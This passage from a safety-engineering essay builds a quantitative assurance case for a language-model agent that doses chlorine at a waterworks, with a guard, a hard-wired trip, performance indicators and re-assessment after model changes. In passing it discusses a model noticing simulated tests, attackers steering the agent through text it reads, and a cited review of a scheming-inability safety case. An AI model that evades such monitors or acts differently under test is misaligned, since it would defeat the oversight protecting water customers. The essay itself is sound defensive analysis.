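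This would mainly affect the waterworks' estimate of *u*, if that estimate came from millions of simulated situations. Simulated readings may be too smooth or contain too many storms, and a capable model could notice. Engineers can replay real instrument records, with their gaps and glitches, but they can't easily confirm that the model mistook the replay for real operation. The estimate of *a* is more reliable because the works counts violations in the log of real operation, although it has to restart the count after each model update. The claim about the guard doesn't change, because the guard only compares a dose with two limits and can't recognise a test.

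## A complete assurance case for the example, and how to keep it valid

The waterworks cannot reach its target of 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year with the model and the guard alone, so suppose it adds a hard-wired trip, a software-free relay circuit with its own chlorine analyser and power supply. If the chlorine in the treated water leaves the trip's limits, the relays disconnect the agent and switch the pump to a conventional controller while the affected water is still in the storage tank.

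### The claim line by line

The trip's failure probability can come from maintenance records. If circuits of this type break down unnoticed once in 100 years of service, and an inspector tests the trip every year, the trip is out of order half a per cent of the time, so its probability of failure on demand is 5 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, in the SIL 2 band.

The guard's probability of imperfection is 10<sup>-3</sup>, a judgement based on proof, code review and tests. A faulty guard can let through only one bad dose, because the first one it misses sets off the trip, which shuts the agent off permanently. The chance that a guard fault ever harms anyone is 10<sup>-3</sup> × (5 × 10<sup>-3</sup>), or 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, and a cautious assessor would assign all of it to the first year. The model's error rate does not affect this figure.

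Shared causes contribute ten times as much. The log records 100 bad doses a year, and the nuclear regulator's claim limits suggest that a common cause might defeat a novel system on one demand in 10,000. At that rate the model and the guard would fail together 0.01 times a year, and the trip reduces this to 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. This is the largest figure so far and has the weakest evidence. It also holds only if nothing defeats the trip at the same time. If one technician miscalibrated every analyser in the works, the trip would give no protection, and one such event in 20,000 years would add another 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

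The two lines together come to 5.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> a year. The maintenance laptop, which causes a serious mistake about once a century, would add another 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> after allowing for the trip, pushing the total just over the target. The works therefore has to route the laptop's commands through the guard.

These figures are the chances of at least one harmful dose in a year. They equal the expected number of harmful doses only if something stops the agent after the first one, which a failed trip cannot do. If a stuck flow meter made every dose harmful for a day while the trip was broken, the expected number for the second line would rise from 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to about 0.014 harmful doses a year. Unless a second detector can halt the agent, the operator should claim only that the chance of any harmful dose in a year is at most one in 10,000.

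### Permitted doses decide the outcome

Harmful commands that obey the rule are the *u* in *a*·*g* + *u* + *b*, and the guard passes all of them. If the only evidence about them is 30,000 simulated commands without harm, then by the rule of three their rate could be as high as one in 10,000, or ten harmful commands a year. If staff restart the agent each time the trip catches one, 0.05 a year still get through, which is 500 times the target. Keeping the agent off after the first one would limit the chance of harm to 0.005, but at that rate the works would have to shut the agent off for good within about five weeks.

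More testing could help in principle. If about 33 million clean commands supported the trip, it would bring *u* within the remaining budget. At one cent each, those commands would cost about $330,000. But the assessor would also have to show that the simulated river behaves like the real one and that the judge of the results recognises every kind of harm.

The alternative is a rule so strict that no permitted sequence of doses can do harm. Suppose the treated water must keep between 0.5 and 4.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the water itself uses up between *w*<sub>min</sub> and *w*<sub>max</sub>. A dose is safe whatever the water does within that range if

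*w*<sub>max</sub> + 0.5 ≤ dose ≤ *w*<sub>min</sub> + 4.0.

Since each permitted dose is safe on its own, every sequence of them is safe too. In dry weather the water might use up 0.5 to 1.5, so the guard would permit doses from 2.0 to 4.5. Over a whole year, with storms, the water might use up 0.5 to 3.5, and the guard would permit only doses from 4.0 to 4.5. If the highest and lowest amounts the water might use up differed by more than 3.5, the guard would permit no dose.

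A single rule for the whole year would refuse nearly every dose the agent proposes in dry weather, usually about 2.0. The works can avoid most of these refusals with separate limits for dry and stormy days, chosen by a conventional cloudiness meter. Even then, the guard would refuse a safe dose of 1.5 on a clear day when the water used up only 0.6. If 3 per cent of commands were of this kind, the guard would block 3,000 safe doses a year along with the 100 bad ones. The works would also use more chlorine than it needs, and customers might taste it.

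Each refusal hands the pump to the conventional controller until the next command. That adds up to about 272 hours a year. The process-industry standard does not let engineers assume that such a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours, so it contributes 0.0027 dangerous failures a year. (It has to run in the background all the time, or a breakdown could go unnoticed until the guard needed it.)

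The strict rule also depends on the river staying within its assumed range. Twenty years of records without an exception would support only a bound of 0.15 exceptions a year, which is far too high. The table uses 0.004 a year, or one in 250 years. To justify that figure, we would need a physical reason, such as an upstream reservoir that dilutes any pollution.

| Source of harm | Times a year it reaches the trip | Chance of harm a year, after the trip | Basis |
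|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the guard | 0.001 | 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | Judged, from proof, review and tests |
| Cause shared by model and guard | 0.01 | 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Number of bad doses measured, chance of a shared failure judged |
| Controller fails while standing in | 0.0027 | 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Hours measured, failure rate set by the standard's limit |
| River leaves the assumed range | 0.004 | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Judged, from records and a physical argument |
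| Total | 0.018 | 8.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | |

The claim holds, but by a small margin. If the model made about 120 bad doses a year instead of 100, the second line would use up that margin. The cheapest improvement is to test the trip every six months, which would halve its failure probability. Every line would then halve too, which shows how heavily the case relies on one relay circuit.

### Doubt about the case itself

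Someone may have made a mistake that none of these lines covers. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments that proved badly wrong. Even a small chance of such a mistake can outweigh the calculated risk, so Strigini recommended "backup claims" in a 2025 workshop talk. These are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed.

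The trip supplies a backup claim at the waterworks. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that everything said about the guard and the rule is worthless. Without the trip, that doubt alone would mean a 1 per cent chance of harm. With the trip and a permanent halt, it adds 0.01 × 0.005, or 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The total is then about 1.4 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, which is still too high. The doubt would have to be no more than about 0.2 per cent, and few people could honestly claim to be that confident about a new kind of plant.

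### The claim with an attacker present

If an attacker can write text that the agent reads but cannot reach the guard, the sensors or the pump, the strict rule still holds. The guard's 10<sup>-3</sup> figure also holds if the assessor allowed for deliberately strange inputs.

The attacker can still make the model propose nothing but bad doses. At 100,000 demands a year, the same claim limit implies ten shared failures, which the trip reduces to 0.05. The works therefore needs the earlier limit of 20 refusals a day, after which the conventional controller takes over. If each attack causes 20 refusals and leaves the controller in charge for a day, it adds about 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to the chance of harm. The works can tolerate one such attack a year. The limit of 20 also leaves less margin than before, because the strict rule already causes eight or nine refusals on an average day, and some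 busy days will reach the limit without an attack.

An attacker who takes over the guard or falsifies its readings leaves only the trip to prevent harm. One such attack has a 0.005 chance of causing harm, which is 50 times the yearly target. If the attacker also knows when the trip is out of order and strikes then, the chance is close to 1, so the works should keep the trip's test results off the network.

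The operator can therefore claim that the chance of any harmful dose in a year is at most about 10<sup>-4</sup>, provided that there is no more than one attack a year and the attacker can only write text for the agent to read.

### Safety performance indicators

A case like this can become false without anyone being harmed, so the works has to monitor the smaller claims that support it. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. A quantity that has no threshold or is not tied to a claim may be useful for managing the plant, but it is not an SPI.

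Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer injures nobody, but if it happens often, the car may have dirty sensors or the safety case may be wrong. Measures like this that give advance warning are called leading indicators, while counts of actual harm are called lagging indicators.

| Indicator at the waterworks | Threshold | Claim that it tests |
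|---|---|---|
| Difference between two flow meters | 3 per cent for an hour | No faulty reading misleads both model and guard |
| Chlorine used up by the water | Within 0.3 of either end of the range | The river stays in its assumed range |
| Time under the conventional controller | 40 hours in a month | The controller stands in for about 272 hours a year |
| Activations of the trip | One | Dangerous doses almost never get as far as the trip |

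The first three are leading indicators. The last is close to a lagging one, since the case predicts one activation in about 56 years. An activation in the first year would be strong evidence that the case is wrong, even if the trip worked and nobody drank the water.

Unlike a safety monitor such as the guard, an indicator need not trigger immediate action. Koopman and Kane point out that some violations appear only across a whole fleet. If a company allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for or the start of a trend.

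Some researchers want indicators to update the confidence in a safety case automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) splits the assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. While the system runs, belief rises slowly as long as no indicator crosses its threshold and drops at once when one does.

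Ordinary counting responds much less. After 10,000 successes, one failure lowers the estimated success rate only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. Herd and colleagues state that their rule is not Bayesian and prioritizes a quick response. Its score therefore seems suitable for deciding when to call a review, but an assessor should not enter it in the table above as a probability.

### Extending the claim as experience accumulates

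An operator can justify a system's operation in stages rather than all at once, an approach called bootstrapping. Limited evidence justifies a short period of operation, and a record without failures from that period helps to justify a longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must be safe for a billion hours over the life of a fleet, but for only 100,000 hours in its first year. If assessors already have good reason to think the system has no faults, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support the first year.

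*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much future operation such a record supports. If an assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that a system has no faults, then after one clean year there is at least a 94 per cent chance that the next five years will be clean too. The same bound holds for a clean period of any length and a following period five times as long.

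A clean record supports a shorter period of future operation if the number of systems grows. If a water company installed the same agent in new works at a steady rate, one clean year would support only about another 17 months, because more systems would share the same allowance. In one of the paper's examples, at 95 per cent confidence, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the supported period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

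A 94 per cent chance of five clean years still leaves a risk of about 1 per cent a year, far above the waterworks target. The guard does better because its starting point is much stronger. Without the trip, the worst-case chance that the guard first misses a bad dose within the next year is 10<sup>-3</sup> at the start, 2.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> after one clean year and 8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> after four.

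Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this way of reasoning. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping from test mileage, arguing that a system is "probably perfect", and releasing updates in phases all expose the public to undue risk. He adds in his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), that testing a car's safety with no driver in it is itself unsafe. He would bootstrap on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing.

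Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence. The talk's criticism of "probably perfect" arguments suggests that some disagreement remains. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the early risk is already tolerable.

Their reply works for the guard, because proof and review justify the initial confidence before anyone drinks the water. It fails for the language model, because no comparable evidence exists and the first customers would in effect be the test. Without the trip, the risk from a guard fault would also be about twelve times as high for people supplied in the first year as for those supplied in the fifth, and waterworks customers can't easily opt out. The trip largely removes this objection, because it lowers the first-year risk from a guard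 fault to 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> without needing any operating record.

### Checking the count every week

Staff who keep checking an indicator can easily mislead themselves. Suppose they test every week whether the model's rate of bad doses is still at most one in 1,000 commands, using all the data so far and a standard test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. After a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly a third, and it keeps rising.

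Sequential methods account for repeated looks at the data. Staff could keep a score that starts at 1, doubles with every bad dose, and is multiplied by 0.998/0.999 with every acceptable one. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at an error rate of two in 1,000, divided by its probability at one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000 or less, the score does not tend to grow, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Staff can therefore check it after every command and raise an alarm at 20. If the model's error rate doubled, the score would typically reach 20 after about 7,700 commands, or four weeks.

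The commands can depend on one another, as long as the chance of a bad dose at each step, given everything that came before, is no higher than the assumed rate. On stormy days that chance is about one in 55, so the score needs a different pair of rates for those days.

Small changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 100 bad doses a year to 122 would make the claim false, but detecting it would take about 16 months, even with a score designed for the purpose. With so thin a margin, the case could be false for more than a year before the count showed it, which is another reason to test the trip more often.

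Restarting a count after every failure is also misleading. Suppose only 5 per cent of a system's test runs finish without a failure. An operator who makes a useless repair after each failed run and starts again has an even chance of a failure-free run within 14 attempts. The failed runs have to stay in the record unless there is good evidence that the repair worked.

### Replacing the model

If the model is replaced, the record of 100 bad doses a year is evidence about a program that no longer runs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this may be too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. With their method, an assessor states how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the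 old one, and can then carry over part of the old evidence.

That confidence is easiest to justify when engineers only add protection. A second checker in front of the guard can stop some bad doses but cannot create new ones, so the bad ones that get through should be a subset of those that got through before. The same argument doesn't apply to replacing the language model, because the new model may make fewer mistakes on average and still go wrong on readings that the old one handled well.

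Old evidence loses most of its value even in an easier case, where the system stays the same and only its operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and collecting more winter data eventually stops helping. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

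The waterworks would have to repeat the following after a change of model:

- the count of bad doses, separately for dry and stormy weather
- the number of refusals and the hours under the conventional controller
- the tests with planted instructions
- the search for causes that the new model and its prompt share with the guard

Replaying a year of readings would cost about $1,000 at one cent a call. Those readings were recorded while the old model was in control, so the works should also let the new model propose doses for a while without carrying them out, and then count again in live operation.

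The trip's records, the guard's proof and the strict rule remain valid, because none of them depends on which model proposes the dose. This is the main benefit gained in exchange for the 3,000 safe doses that the rule blocks each year. A case based on 33 million clean tests of the old model would have to be redone from the start.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) suggest revising the written argument at well-defined points between missions. For the waterworks, this would mean changing models in a dry week, never during a storm. Research offers little further guidance, since only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time. Medical regulation is further ahead, as the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on plans in which makers of AI-enabled medical devices set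 out changes in advance. A waterworks could write a similar plan.

### Conditions that void the claim

A safety case should state what would make it invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this point. The case depended on the model lacking the capabilities to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, but developers were working to improve some of those capabilities. The reviewers wanted the case to explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it and how long it was meant to hold.

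The waterworks claim no longer holds if any of these things happens:

- Anyone changes the guard's code or limits. The revised guard needs its own probability of imperfection.
- The operator replaces the model or rewrites its prompt and has not repeated the work above.
- The model proposes more than about 120 bad doses a year.
- The river leaves its assumed range, or the works starts drawing water from another source. Bensalem and colleagues treat this as a general rule for agents: outside the conditions for which engineers certified the system, every later guarantee lapses.
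- The trip fails a test, misses one, or has been bypassed.
- A route to the pump opens that avoids the guard.
- The agent gains permission to change the limits, the alarms or the logs.
- An attacker reaches the guard, its sensors or the pump.
- The trip activates and nobody can explain why.

In each of these situations, the agent should stay disconnected until an assessor has approved a revised assurance case. But the conventional controller can't replace it indefinitely under the same target. If the controller ran all year at the failure rate that the standard lets engineers assume, the chance of harm, even with the trip's protection, would be about 4.4 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, more than four times the target. The yearly budget above leaves room for the controller to run for about 500 hours, or three weeks.
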